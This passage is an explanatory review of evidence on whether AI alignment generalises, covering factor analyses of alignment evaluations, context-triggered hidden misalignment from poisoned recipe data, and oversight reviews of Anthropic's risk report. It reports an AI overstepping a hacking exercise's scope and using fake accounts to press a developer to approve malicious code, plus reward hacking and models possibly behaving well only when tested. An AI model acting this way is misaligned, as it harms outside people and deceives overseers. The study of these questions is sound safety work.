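Jagadeesh and colleagues applied this to 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment evaluations. The first component explained 28.2% of the variation, and the average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores to remove any real relationship, the first component still explained 15.3% to 20.8%, and the average correlation was between −0.019 and 0.029. So the evaluations have something in common, but the first component leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even two tests of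 reward hacking were not strongly correlated.

Capability accounts for part of what the scores have in common. After the researchers removed the part of each score that was predictable from results in science, mathematics and coding, the average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component's share hardly changed, at 28.8%.

Capability benchmarks seem to vary together much more closely. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, analysed scores on five benchmarks for models that had not been through post-training. He used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the scores vary in:

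$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_5)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots+\lambda_5^2}$$

Each $\lambda$ is the amount of variation along one component. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one component, and 5 if it is spread equally over all five. Amin reports a ratio of 1.38 for 26 models, most of them small, and 1.22 for 27 others, most of them larger. A ratio of 1.22 implies that the first component explains about 90% of the variation.

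Scores for 13 models on the alignment evaluations can vary along at most 12 components. If the largest explains 28.2% of the variance, the same ratio for these evaluations must be between about 3.8 and 7.9.

This comparison isn't a fair test of whether capability is a single factor and alignment is several. Amin's models range from tiny to very large, and larger models score higher on almost everything, which by itself produces a strong first component. OpenAI's 13 models are much more similar to one another. The 33 alignment evaluations also differ more in format than the five benchmarks do, and any unreliability in the scores lowers the correlations between them. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give the same models equal numbers of alignment and capability tests of similar reliability.

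The two kinds of test also overlap. One of Amin's five benchmarks measures truthfulness. In the smaller models of one family, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved, with a correlation of −0.989. In larger models the two rose together, and the size at which the relationship reversed depended on the design and the training data. Developers' choices therefore partly determine whether a more capable model gives more truthful answers.

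Correlations between models can also miss a trait that training can change. If every OpenAI model had the same amount of general honesty, it would explain none of the differences between their scores, yet extra training could still raise it and improve many scores at once. The training experiment is therefore better evidence of a general trait than the factor analysis.

### What the graders can't see

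Sceptics reply that all these evaluations measure behaviour that a grader can recognise. A model that behaved badly only when nobody was likely to notice could score the same as an aligned one.

Evans's team has shown how easily tests can miss misalignment. They trained a model mostly on normal recipes, but put something harmful in every recipe with fish or seafood. When they asked the model how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The team also tried to repair misaligned models by diluting the bad data, by further training on good behaviour, and by inoculation prompting, which gives an innocent reason for the bad examples. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the original training data. Some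 of the success of inoculation prompting may therefore be superficial.

It is also hard to tell why a model behaves well in a test. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

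Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among its limitations. Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often, or have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes, and some kinds of misalignment may appear only in particular contexts. The company still concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked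 only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

If the risk is low mainly because these models have limited ability, their safety record is weak evidence about whether training produces good goals. Limited ability also may not keep the risk low for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

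Current models' limited ability also makes evaluations of them more informative. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and activity logs. In the OpenAI study, monitors that read the models' reasoning detected misbehaviour at least as well after the beneficial training as in the baseline, so the models probably aren't faking the improvement. The same scores would be much weaker evidence if they came from a model that could hide its behaviour.

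### What each side can conclude

Optimists can fairly say that good conduct has some general structure, because a small amount of training on health conversations made a model cheat less at programming. This should not have happened if developers had to specify good behaviour separately for every situation. The result is in tension with Yudkowsky's view that alignment has no simple core comparable to the core of general intelligence.

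But an attractor in Soares's sense would draw models towards alignment from many kinds of training, including training that doesn't aim at it. The helpfulness control is evidence against such an attractor, because the same conversations produced a significant improvement only when the researchers rewarded the right traits. Reward hacking shows that a different reward can push a model's general conduct away from alignment. Such a general trait resembles the goal $g$ in the earlier toy model, where every task can change $g$ and the rewards determine its final value.

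Pessimists can therefore still claim that the training signal decides the outcome. But they have less reason to say that alignment is always narrow and easily lost, since the trained behaviour spread to new subjects and survived some attempts to remove it. The accuracy of the reward matters more when it shapes a trait that affects behaviour across many subjects.

Evans expects narrow good behaviour to spread much as narrow bad behaviour does, but points out that almost any kind of misalignment is bad, while developers want one particular kind of alignment and want it to be extremely reliable. If a billion people use a model each month and one in 1,000 encounters seriously misaligned behaviour, a million people encounter it. An average gain of nine points doesn't show that failures are rare enough to prevent harm on that scale.

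Evans would like researchers to build realistic models with known misalignment and check whether proposed methods catch it. Researchers could test the beneficial training the same way. One group would give a model a hidden fault that appears only in an unusual context, as with the seafood recipes. A second group, without knowing the context, would train the model on beneficial traits and try to certify it as safe. If the fault disappeared even in the context that used to trigger it, that would be much better evidence of a general trait than higher scores on tests the model could already recognise.
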